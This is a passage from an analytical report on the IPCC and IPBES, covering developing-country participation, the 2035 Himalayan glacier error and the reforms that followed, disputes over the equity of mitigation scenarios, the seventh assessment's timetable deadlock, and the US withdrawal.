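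More time would help, but some governments want the seventh assessment's reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. This is partly why governments have disagreed over the timetable. An interviewee in CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* says a shorter schedule is a worry because, in governments with small teams, the same experts often write and review the reports.

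Small delegations are also at a disadvantage in the approval session. Hughes looked at five sessions that approved synthesis reports, which combine the findings of the working groups. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate. But delegation size is not the only factor. India averaged fewer than three delegates at these sessions and Japan averaged 15, yet India spoke far more often when governments approved the sixth assessment's three main summaries. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions at those three meetings.

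The March 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, ended on Sunday evening, 49 hours late, after delegates had worked around the clock from Friday, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). By Saturday night most delegates from developing countries had left, many because they could not change their travel plans. The secretariat offered to help them stay longer, but almost none could. On Sunday Brazil's delegate announced that he had to go too, which left nobody from South America or Africa in the room.

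The remaining delegates informally agreed not to change the text unless they had to, because changes would be unfair to those who had left. They still argued over a figure in the longer synthesis report showing that every region needed more investment in cutting emissions. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to remove it. China and Mexico replied that many developing countries supported it. The figure stayed, but the absent countries had to rely on others to argue for it.

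### Whose research the reports cite

The sixth assessment's physical science report has about 13,500 citations. In *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* (2023), Connors and Chavelli traced where the cited authors worked. They estimate that more than 80% were in the Global North, although 185 countries were represented. Three-quarters of the cited papers had at least one author in the United States or Britain. By their estimate, only 11 references were in a language other than English: four in French, four in Spanish, two in German and one in Portuguese. Connors had worked in the unit that supported the report's authors, so this was partly an insider's analysis.

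The authors read more widely than their citations show. In a survey of more than 150 of the report's authors and review editors, about 20% said that their chapter had assessed research in languages other than English, including Arabic, Bangla, Chinese and Farsi. The physical science report may also be an extreme case, because it relies on global climate models, and most of the expensive centres that run them are in rich countries. Research on local impacts and adaptation could well come from a different mix of countries.

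Some of the imbalance comes from unequal access to papers. Most of the ten journals the report cited most are not free to read by default, or charge researchers a fee to make a paper free. Looking across science, *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) found that researchers in the Global South report less access to papers through their institutions. On average, 61% of references from Global South countries are to paywalled articles, compared with 66% from the Global North. The gap is modest and could have other causes, but it fits what IPCC authors describe. Saheb calls access to literature the biggest barrier for experts from the Global South, because they cannot assess papers they are unable to read.

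Better access would not help where nobody has done the research. Bea Maas, a biologist at the University of Vienna, says in PreventionWeb's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, "With no relevant research, relevant recommendations are left out." A Kenyan lead author can make sure a chapter uses existing studies of Kenyan rainfall, but cannot supply missing ones. New authors can join within one assessment cycle, but the evidence may take decades to change.

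### What the IPCC has tried

A special IPCC committee, reporting alongside the first assessment, attributed developing countries' limited participation to poor information and communication, too few people, weak institutions and a lack of money. The IPCC now pays for authors from developing countries to travel to its meetings, while developed countries are expected to pay for their own. Prabir Patra, an Indian scientist working in Japan, says that participants from the Global South almost always get full or partial funding. This removes one barrier, but travel funding does not cover the months of work between meetings.

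Chapter scientists, assistants who gather literature and manage references, can take on some of that work. Governments and institutions in developed countries have mostly provided this support, so it has often gone to authors who were already well supported. Access to journals has also been uneven. Publishers gave free access to authors working on the fourth assessment's physical science report, but the IPCC struggled to extend this to the other groups. For the sixth assessment, it offered access through the UN Environment Programme, which Saheb found "very complicated" to use.

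Each IPCC working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but by convention the developing-country co-chair opens the approval session and the developed-country co-chair does most of the chairing. Chapters usually pair their coordinating lead authors in a similar way, and authors interviewed about the process said that the one from the developed country leads. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the physical science group for the sixth assessment, saw tensions in early meetings and hired a company to train authors to work across cultures. She found the training "very useful" and wanted it to be compulsory, at least for the bureau.

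The IPCC used its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money to fund scholarships for doctoral students from developing countries working on climate change. Some of them might later become IPCC authors or produce research for the IPCC to cite. IAP, a network of science academies, ran a webinar on how to apply for the seventh assessment and published advice that included guidance for applicants from the Global South.

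Changes in membership are much easier to show than changes in the reports. Masson-Delmotte argues that a diverse team produces a sharper assessment because its members know the literature of more regions and are less prone to groupthink. This is plausible, but the main evidence is testimony from participants. A better test would compare the drafts and references of chapters with different author teams, allowing for how much research exists on each subject.

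The effect of having delegates in the room is easier to trace. Earlier in the Interlaken session, governments discussed a passage on past carbon dioxide emissions that focused on the years since 1990. India, supported by China, South Africa, Brazil and others, asked for the record since 1850, in which 58% of emissions came before 1990. New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed how fast emissions had grown since 1990. The authors confirmed that both figures were accurate, and the summary included both. Governments had a similar argument over time spans in Berlin in 2014, but in Interlaken developing countries added a finding.

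At the end of the Interlaken session, Brazil and Mexico asked the IPCC to schedule longer meetings or pay for a second delegate from each developing country. Either change would make it more likely that the countries with the fewest authors are still present when governments settle the final wording, though it would not change whose research the reports cite.

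## Errors and disputed expertise at the IPCC

Authors can misjudge the research they assess. The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, for example, wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Authors can also report research accurately when most of it rests on an assumption that many countries reject. The IPCC faced this problem with its 2022 report on mitigation, which drew on hundreds of scenarios where, critics argue, today's inequality between world regions continues to 2050.

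### How the 2035 claim got into print

The claim, in the chapter on Asia, was that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and would very probably disappear by 2035 or sooner if the present rate continued. The next sentence contradicted it with a projection that their total area would likely shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

The IPCC's source for the date was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF that was not based on peer-reviewed research. *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reports that the magazine *New Scientist* traced the date in January 2010 to a 1999 interview with a scientist. *Himalayan Hype*, a blog post on Science 2.0, names the scientist as Syed Iqbal Hasnain and argues that the IPCC had relied on possibly inaccurate press accounts of Hasnain's views.

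The IPCC keeps reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders could later work out how the claim had survived. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) uses that record to show that six experts reviewed the passage in the first draft and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The IPCC authors replied that they had missed this, but they did not change the text.

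Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region. She supplied references, including two peer-reviewed articles reporting that glaciers there were expanding. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version. This is a small example of how poor access to journals can affect the content of an assessment.

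The Indian government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling the conclusion "very drastic" and asking for a supporting reference or a deletion. The drafters shortened that part of the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter, and part of it stayed in the Technical Summary. Nobody seems to have applied India's objection to the chapter, whose wording governments do not approve.

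The chapter's review editors did not catch the unanswered comments. They had a lot to read, since the second draft of the Asia chapter alone drew 526 comments from experts and 145 from governments.

### The IPCC's first response

When the story broke, Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told Bloomberg that the panel would comment after examining the facts. He added that "the science doesn't change", according to Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010). India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, was already publicly criticising the claim.

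On 20 January, the IPCC's leaders issued a statement expressing regret that the panel's standards of evidence had been applied poorly and describing the estimates as "poorly substantiated" (IPCC, 2010). They did not give a better estimate, but they defended as robust the synthesis report's broader conclusion that glacier loss would accelerate and reduce water supplies.

They had good grounds for that defence. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined the impacts report and concluded that the errors did not affect the assessment's key findings. But the InterAcademy Council described the IPCC's responses to reported errors as slow and inadequate. Polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science, although the glacier story does not explain all of the decline. A few weeks earlier, someone had released private emails between climate scientists,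 many of them IPCC contributors, and critics had used them to allege that the scientists misrepresented data.

### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the Council to review how the IPCC worked. The Council appointed a committee of twelve, led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. In about four months, the committee took evidence from more than 400 people. It examined the IPCC's procedures rather than climate science, and judged the assessment process successful overall.

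The committee found that the IPCC's rules on sources outside journals were adequate but authors had not always followed them. Some respondents wanted the IPCC to use only peer-reviewed work. The committee disagreed, because journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science in the 2001 assessment, but only 59% on impacts and 36% on mitigation. A ban on other sources would have excluded government statistics, energy data and reports from farmers' cooperatives, and left the IPCC with less to say about places that few academics study.

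Peer review inside the IPCC was also less independent than it looked. The co-chairs responsible for producing a report also choose the review editors who check it. The committee suggested that a separate group could oversee the review, but was unsure which scientific body had the standing to do so.

Management was also a weakness. Member governments usually met once a year, and between meetings nobody had clear authority to correct a report or answer critics. The committee therefore recommended creating an executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science, and appointing a senior scientist as executive director.

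### The reforms and how they work

Governments adopted most of the changes at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. Under the new rules on sources, the IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed literature but still allows reports from governments, industry and research institutions. It excludes blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications, and generally excludes newspapers and magazines. Authors must check the quality of every source and send a copy of any that is not publicly available to the staff who support their working group.

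These rules would have barred authors from citing the 1999 magazine interview directly, but not from citing the WWF report that repeated it, and authors were already required to check such reports in 2007. The instruction that experts from one working group should cross-check passages that overlap with their field may be more useful, because glacier specialists worked mainly on the physical science report, while the 2035 claim was in the report on impacts.

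The IPCC's error protocol lets anyone use its website to flag a possible mistake in a published report. The executive committee oversees how the IPCC handles these submissions and tells the member governments which errors it has corrected. According to its terms of reference, the committee also deals with other urgent matters between meetings and with public communication.

The IPCC took longer to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. Before 2011 it had none for its chair or authors, and critics had asked about Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies. The Council did not investigate that complaint. It defined a conflict as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Under this definition, a strong opinion is not a conflict, because a team can balance it by including people who disagree.

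The Council wanted the policy to cover everyone directly involved in preparing reports, including review editors and technical staff. Governments adopted the policy in Abu Dhabi and a disclosure form later that year, and a dedicated committee now handles conflicts of interest.

Fifteen years later, members of the IPCC's bureau still found the system hard to follow. In a paper for a March 2026 meeting, the IPCC (2026) recorded complaints that it was unclear what happened after a form revealed an interest, and that working groups treated similar cases differently. Some members wanted candidates to submit the form when they were nominated, because removing an author later upsets a team's balance. Others, including members from Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Tanzania, objected or preferred a simple statement in the call for nominations. They worried that early forms would discourage experts from developing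 countries and exclude people because of the sector they worked in.

The IPCC did not adopt everything the Council proposed. Its executive committee consists of its own elected leaders, with senior staff as advisers and no outsiders, and a Secretary rather than an executive director still runs the secretariat. The Council wanted reports to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed, but the 2011 rules put all sources in the ordinary reference list. The Council also wanted authors to document that they had considered the full range of views, but the rules only require them to consider it. The independence of review was still unsettled in 2026, when one bureau member was still asking for rules to stop review editors coming from the same institutions as the authors they check.

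### Calibrated confidence

The Council also criticised how authors expressed certainty. In the 2007 assessment, each working group used a different scale. The group on impacts mostly used a confidence scale, on which "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10, and "very low" less than 1 in 10. The physical science group preferred a likelihood scale for particular outcomes, on which "likely" meant a probability above 66% and "very likely" above 90%. The mitigation group described only the amount of evidence and how far experts agreed.

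The Council's examples included a warning in the summary on impacts that harvests on unirrigated land in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50%" by 2020. The authors gave this claim high confidence, which on their scale meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but it rested on a small number of unpublished studies. It was also nearly impossible to refute, because "up to 50%" covers a fall of 2% as well as one of 50%. A reader could easily have concluded that the authors were 80% sure that African harvests would halve.

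In 2011 governments endorsed common guidance for all the working groups. Authors first judge how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees, then combine the two judgments into a level of confidence, which no longer stands for a numerical probability. They use the likelihood terms only for outcomes to which they can assign a probability. Under this guidance, a few unpublished studies of African yields would count as limited evidence, so authors would find it hard to justify high confidence. The scale still depends on expert judgment, but authors must separate how much they know from how likely they think something is.

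### The dispute over mitigation scenarios

The 2022 report on mitigation contained no comparable error. Its best-known finding was that global greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The figure is the median of 97 scenarios, each from an integrated assessment model, which is a computer model that links the economy, energy use, land and emissions.

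Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, examined what those scenarios assume about different parts of the world. Modellers had submitted 2,425 scenarios to the IPCC, and 1,202 passed its checks. Of these, 700 were compatible with the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, and 556 of those used the same ten world regions. The paper compares the regions' average income, energy use and emissions in these scenarios.

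In the 1.5°C scenarios, income per person (in 2010 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries) rises from about $55,000 in 2020 to $72,000 in 2050 in North America, and from about $3,000 to $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The average North American in 2050 still uses six to eight times as much energy as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. This energy use includes renewables, so the scenarios have sub-Saharan Africa using little energy overall, not just little fossil fuel.

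*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, also covers where the models remove carbon dioxide from the air or capture it for storage. Developing countries account for between 65% and 85% of this removal and capture before the world reaches net zero. When the target loosens from 1.5°C to 2°C, the extra room for emissions goes disproportionately to developed countries.

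Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, attribute these results to how the models work. Most models calculate the cheapest way to meet a global target, so they select tree planting in Asia if it costs less than replacing gas in North America. The models also need a rule for comparing the welfare of rich and poor regions. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so a model that maximised total welfare would produce large transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Modellers commonly prevent this by giving more weight to the welfare of rich regions, a technique called Negishi weighting. Kanitkar and Jayaraman argue that this preserves existing income inequalities.

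They also object to how the IPCC gathered the scenarios. Two models, one German and one Austrian, produced 49% of the 556 scenarios, while the only model from a developing country, Brazil's, produced 6%. The IPCC accepted only scenarios that came from a formal model and ran to 2100. This rule would exclude a scenario that shared out emission cuts fairly but stopped in 2050. The Austrian institute, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), also maintained the database to which modellers submitted their work, which Kanitkar and Jayaraman see as a possible conflict of interest.

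The median of the scenarios partly reflects which teams submitted the most, because the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. The IPCC's summary warned that most of them "do not make explicit assumptions about global equity", and said that the IPCC was neutral about the assumptions behind them. Even so, governments at later UN climate summits quoted the 43% as a cut that the 1.5°C goal requires.

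The critics published the 2023 version with Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, and advised developing countries not to use the scenarios as a benchmark in climate negotiations. But the 2024 paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and modellers have since accepted much of its diagnosis.

### The modellers' reply

Several IIASA researchers and other leading modellers helped write *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026). (Shonali Pachauri, the lead author, is not the former IPCC chair.) They agree that modelling teams are mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, and that many contributors to the IPCC's mitigation reports work in or alongside those teams. They also accept that models that choose the cheapest emissions cuts first often place the earliest cuts in regions with the least money and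 weakest institutions to carry them out.

They defend the models on two main points. Models minimise cost by default, but modellers can get fairer results by setting different carbon prices or emission budgets for each region. In the most widely used storyline about future development, income inequality already falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years, so the storyline may, if anything, be too optimistic about equality.

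The critics' own figures partly support this. In the scenarios, North American income is about 18 times that of sub-Saharan Africa in 2020 and 8 times in 2050, so inequality is not literally frozen. But the gap in dollars grows from about $52,000 to $63,000. Whether the ratio or the dollar gap matters more is partly a question of fairness, which models cannot settle.

Modellers have also argued that where emissions fall and who pays for the cuts are separate questions. In *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments*, Pachauri and colleagues describe the cost-effective pathways as "agnostic" about who should finance them, so analysts can work out each region's fair share afterwards. Rich countries could pay for solar plants in Africa, for example. This answers part of the criticism, but Pachauri and colleagues acknowledge that the transfers could range from hundreds of billions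 to trillions of dollars and would face political opposition. Without the transfers, poor regions would have to make the cuts without financial help. Even with them, the scenarios would still project low energy use for those regions.

Kanitkar and Jayaraman have built alternatives that keep to almost the same global carbon budget but require faster cuts in developed countries and give developing countries more time. These show that dividing the budget differently is arithmetically possible, but not that rich countries could cut emissions that fast or that their voters would accept it.

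### Why better procedure would not settle it

A careful reviewer could have stopped the 2035 claim by looking for its source or reading Fowler's references. The claim was false by standards everyone involved accepted, and the IPCC's leaders could say so within days of checking it.

The same reviewer could check every citation in the scenarios chapter and find nothing wrong. The error protocol does not help, since the 43% is a correct median. A disclosure form may show that an author works for a modelling institute, but most people who know these models well have some such tie, and excluding them would leave few who could assess the work. Calibrated language may even make matters worse, because agreement between studies counts as a reason for confidence, and a shared assumption tends to make models' results agree. Appointing more authors from the Global South would help them challenge the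 framing, but they would still have to assess the same scenarios.

Some of the remedies lie outside the IPCC. Governments and foundations could pay for modelling teams in Africa and South Asia, though these would need years to produce results. Pachauri and colleagues want modellers to involve people from underrepresented regions in designing scenarios, and to include effort-sharing rules in those scenarios from the start. They note that work has begun on scenarios in which incomes converge faster and on a database of national scenarios.

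The IPCC could act sooner on how it selects and presents scenarios. Kanitkar and Jayaraman want it to accept scenarios that do not come from these models, stop reporting medians as if they described a statistical sample, and state the main assumptions wherever it publicises the results. Pachauri and colleagues also warn against relying on medians, and cite the European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change as a better example. The board tested scenarios for feasibility and international fairness, then recommended that the EU cut its net emissions by 90–95% from 1990 levels by 2040, a larger cut than the median scenario implied.

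## How IPCC findings enter climate policy

The European Union's advisory board took published scenarios, applied its own tests and gave policymakers a number, but IPCC findings rarely pass so directly from research to decision. Hughes contrasts this linear picture with what researchers have observed, which is closer to a circulation. Negotiators in the UN climate talks put questions to the IPCC, IPCC authors present their findings at the talks, and delegates move between the two. Either scientists or diplomats may first propose a number, and both have usually worked on it by the time it appears in a decision.

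Climate negotiators requested the IPCC's special report on land use, published in 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 let countries count some of the carbon that their forests absorbed towards their targets. This was controversial, and in June 1998 the scientific advisory body of the UN climate convention (the 1992 treaty under which the talks took place) asked the IPCC what the science could support. The researcher Fogel observed both the talks and the session at which governments approved the report. According to Hughes, Fogel found that the report supplied a scientific basis and a method for policies that governments had devised "for political and economic reasons". Governments also kept bargaining over those policies while they approved the text.

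Scientists created the "Bali Box", a table in the IPCC's 2007 mitigation report that gave ranges of emission cuts for developed and developing countries under different climate targets. Under the strictest target, developed countries would cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. When governments met in Bali that December to start work on a successor to Kyoto, the box gave them a specific proposal for how to share the effort, which was their hardest question. Researchers Lahn and Sundqvist traced the box from the report into the negotiations. It shaped what governments argued about, even though they rejected the formula and their final decision cites only the page numbers in a footnote.

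### The 1.5°C report

Small island states had campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, while most governments and researchers focused on 2°C. In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In the same decision, they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emission pathways that would limit warming to that level. The IPCC accepted a few months later.

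Earlier IPCC reports had helped inform the Paris goal, but Hughes cites research showing that 1.5°C was not a significant scientific subject before the agreement. The invitation helped make it one. Modelling teams ran new scenarios, and other researchers compared a world at 1.5°C with one at 2°C, partly so that the IPCC would have research to assess.

The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C was among the assessments most relevant to policymakers, because governments had asked for it and set its date. Governments adopted the 1.5°C target first, for reasons that included the survival of low-lying islands, and a large amount of research followed, so the volume of that research is not evidence that scientists chose the target. A scientist could think the report sound and still doubt that the target was achievable.

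Governments unanimously approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of global warming in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. Its best-known finding was that in pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

### Katowice and the word "welcome"

Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted the convention's scientific advisory body to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The body works by consensus, and neither side gave way, so it closed its session without a conclusion on the report. In the conference's final decision a week later, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion", but not its findings, and invited countries to use the information in it.

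The four governments did not block the summary in Incheon, but they declined to endorse it in Katowice. This counts against the main argument for line-by-line approval, which is that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed to.

Their position was less inconsistent than it looks. A government that approves a summary agrees that it reflects the research fairly, whereas welcoming a report in climate talks suggests that the report should guide what governments do next. The United States had drawn this distinction in Incheon, where it said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Buchanan and Keohane's content-independent reason also does not oblige a government to act on what it has accepted.

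The dispute therefore shows that approving a report does not commit a government to the political consequences of its findings. Approval may still help a finding enter later decisions. The quarrel in Katowice was mainly over the report's status, not its 45% figure. In Glasgow in 2021, governments wrote into their main decision that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut by 2030. All four governments that had objected in Katowice took part in the talks and did not block the text. But the United States, one of the four, had changed presidents in the meantime, so approval cannot fully explain why the figure was adopted.

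### What would count as influence

The easiest evidence to find is an IPCC finding in a text that governments have adopted, such as the Glasgow decision. The decision shows that negotiators found the number useful, but not that any of them acted differently because of it. Negotiators can also cite a report to support what they already wanted, as both sides tried to do with the Berlin charts.

A change in a government's position would be better evidence, but it is harder to document. Governments rarely say that a report changed their minds, and positions also shift with elections, energy prices and pressure from other countries.

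The influence of IPCC findings is sometimes easier to trace in changes to the law. A week after the Incheon session, British ministers asked their statutory adviser, the Climate Change Committee, what the new report meant for the country's targets. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament made that the legal target, replacing an 80% cut. Each of these steps is on the public record, but ministers had said in 2016 that they expected to legislate for net zero at some point, so the report may have affected the date and the details more than the direction.

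Most of the studies that Hughes reviews trace a figure or a target through documents and meetings, recording who used it and how it changed. They provide good evidence that IPCC findings reach negotiators and shape the terms of their arguments. They also show that the negotiations influence the IPCC, which a count of citations would miss. But they cannot show what governments would have agreed without the IPCC, because there have been no comparable climate talks without it.

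Participants make stronger claims about the IPCC's influence. Bill Hare, who heads the research and advocacy group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable dispute that the sixth assessment was a "critical element" in the first global stocktake. The Paris Agreement requires this review of collective progress every five years. IPCC authors and co-chairs took part in the stocktake's workshops, pushed back on governments' arguments and, in Hare's view, provided the basis for the conclusion that countries had not done enough. Hare wants the next reports out in time for the second stocktake, so his account is partly advocacy. Matti Goldberg, who used to work for the climate convention's secretariat, expects timely reports to put more pressure on countries but not to change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind their positions.

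### The fight over the seventh assessment's timetable

Governments act as though the timing of IPCC reports matters. The second global stocktake ends at a climate conference in November 2028, and since January 2024 governments have failed to agree on whether the IPCC should finish its three main reports by then. In earlier assessment cycles they settled the timetable within two years of starting, but the seventh cycle, which began in July 2023, still doesn't have one.

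Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, as Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted. At an October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the approval dates in each:

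| Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports ready for the November 2028 conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |

The last of these came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it ideal. Even the fastest would deliver only the physical science report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

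Governments that want more time make two arguments, one about inclusion and the other about the IPCC's purpose. India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia say that overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions would overwhelm governments with small teams. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's focal point for the IPCC, adds that researchers in developing countries need longer to carry out and publish studies before the literature cut-off. Saudi Arabia also says that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying the stocktake, and India points out that matching this stocktake would not fix the timing for the next one, because assessments usually take longer than five years. IPCC members had noticed the mismatch by 2017. They considered five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with interim updates, and special reports timed for each stocktake, but the group they set up could not agree on any of these.

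Supporters of the faster schedule deny that it is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis noted that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last, and Luxembourg said the pandemic had delayed the sixth assessment, making the fifth a fairer comparison. The IPCC's co-chairs said they had overlapped the reviews so that experts could see two drafts together. They also offered longer review periods in October 2025, without success.

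The inclusion argument has merit, because small delegations do struggle with reviews and approval sessions. But it is less persuasive because the small island states and the least developed countries, which are among those with the least capacity, have as groups asked for the earlier dates. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also called some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate. The same government can obstruct the process and still raise a legitimate concern about inclusion.

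Outsiders know who argued what mainly because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, has writers at IPCC sessions. Governments have also disagreed about the IPCC's own minutes. At a March 2026 session in Bangkok, Germany and France objected that the draft records of earlier meetings did not name speakers. Saudi Arabia suggested identifying each speaker only as from a developed or a developing country, according to the Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Governments postponed the records of three sessions. If the public cannot see which governments are holding up a report, it has little chance of holding them accountable.

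By October the dispute had spread to the budget. The rival timetables put author meetings and review periods at different points in 2027, so a budget for that year could favour one timetable over another. The Addis Ababa meeting ended with neither a timetable nor a budget. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget, the secretariat may not spend even the money it has.

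Governments resumed the session online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session that fewer than ten managed to join. Most African countries were therefore absent, although both sides of the dispute appeal to the needs of developing countries.

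Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said they needed to decide by the end of 2026 to keep publication in 2028 possible. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC could continue its work "but under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

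If the impacts and mitigation reports miss the second stocktake, governments will turn to other sources. In the first, they already used sources such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the gap between pledges and targets, and analysis by the International Energy Agency and Oxfam. Governments did not approve those line by line, so the second stocktake would be a rough test of how much approval adds. The case for approval would be stronger if delegates dismissed the substitutes as figures they had not agreed to, and weaker if they used them much as they used the IPCC's.

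### What the United States has left

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention. Trump justified all 66 withdrawals with a single general finding that membership is contrary to US interests.

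Only the treaties have a formal withdrawal process. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. On 27 February 2026, it gave notice that it would also leave the climate convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026), so the country is still legally a party to the convention.

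The IPCC has no exit procedure. The day after Trump's order, it said participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". A government leaves when it stops attending meetings, nominating authors and contributing money, and the United States had already stopped all three in 2025. A later administration could return just as easily. A month after the announcement, the chief executive of IPBES, Luthando Dziba, was still waiting for official confirmation of the US withdrawal.

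American scientists are still taking part in the IPCC after their government's exit. The 55 IPCC authors at US institutions joined the author list through channels other than the US government, and a group of universities and several philanthropies have been raising money for their travel. The lost staff may be harder to replace. NASA ended its contract for the unit supporting the mitigation report and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by one of that report's two co-chairs, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit.

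The United States has provided about 30% of all the voluntary contributions the IPCC has ever received, around $67 million, but paid nothing in 2025. Other governments covered an earlier American cut in 2017. This time, the IPCC was already warning of an "accelerating decline" in contributions, and its spending had exceeded its income for several years. The US exit makes that shortage worse, but the budget crisis of late 2026 was about permission to spend and was not caused by the exit.

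IPBES has coped better so far. The United States was its largest national donor in 2024, with about $1.2 million, and had sent nothing by October 2025. Carbon Brief's *Cropped 11 February 2026* (2026) reports that total government contributions still rose by about $1.2 million, mostly because Britain gave over $1.3 million more and the EU, which had paid nothing the year before, sent about $2.7 million. The EU tends to pay for several years at once, so some of that increase may not recur.

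The effect on either body's standing is harder to judge. Unless the US government returns, it will have no say in the wording of the seventh assessment. Its absence removes one source of pressure on the text, but also any commitment that would come from having agreed to it. American delegates had attended every IPCC plenary from 1988 until 2025 and joined the consensus on the sixth assessment's summaries, yet a new president could withdraw from the panel without disputing any of its findings.

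David Obura, the chair of IPBES, said at its February 2026 meeting in Manchester, the first without a US delegation, that the absence had no effect on the meeting. In Carbon Brief's *IPBES chair Dr David Obura* (2026), he says the damage comes afterwards, when a major economy does not adopt the policies that the assessments call for. Dziba worries more about losing expertise than money, because another donor can cover a missing payment. The United States has thousands of leading specialists in the fields that IPBES assesses, and Dziba says those who work for the government may find it hard to continue.

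## How IPBES tried to include more regions and more kinds of knowledge

Losing its American specialists will hurt IPBES, but its founders never meant it to rely on specialists alone. They wanted developing countries to participate fully, and they wanted IPBES to draw on what farmers, fishers and Indigenous communities know. It has made more progress in including different regions than in including different kinds of knowledge, and natural scientists still dominate it. Wider participation has not prevented bitter arguments over its summaries.

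### Why negotiators wanted a different body

Most of the countries with the greatest variety of species are developing countries, and they have sovereignty over their natural resources. An assessment of the world's biodiversity is therefore partly a judgment on how these countries use their land. It also needs more local evidence than climate science does, because the loss of a mangrove forest mainly affects the coast where it grew, while a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted.

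After the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large one-off review, ended in 2005, governments began discussing a permanent successor. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most delegates at an early round of talks supported a body that would carry out assessments, and they stressed capacity-building and fair participation for developing countries. Delegates from 85 countries were still discussing whether to create the body when they met in Busan, South Korea, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 June 2010* (2010). They decided to go ahead, and governments founded IPBES in Panama City in April 2012.

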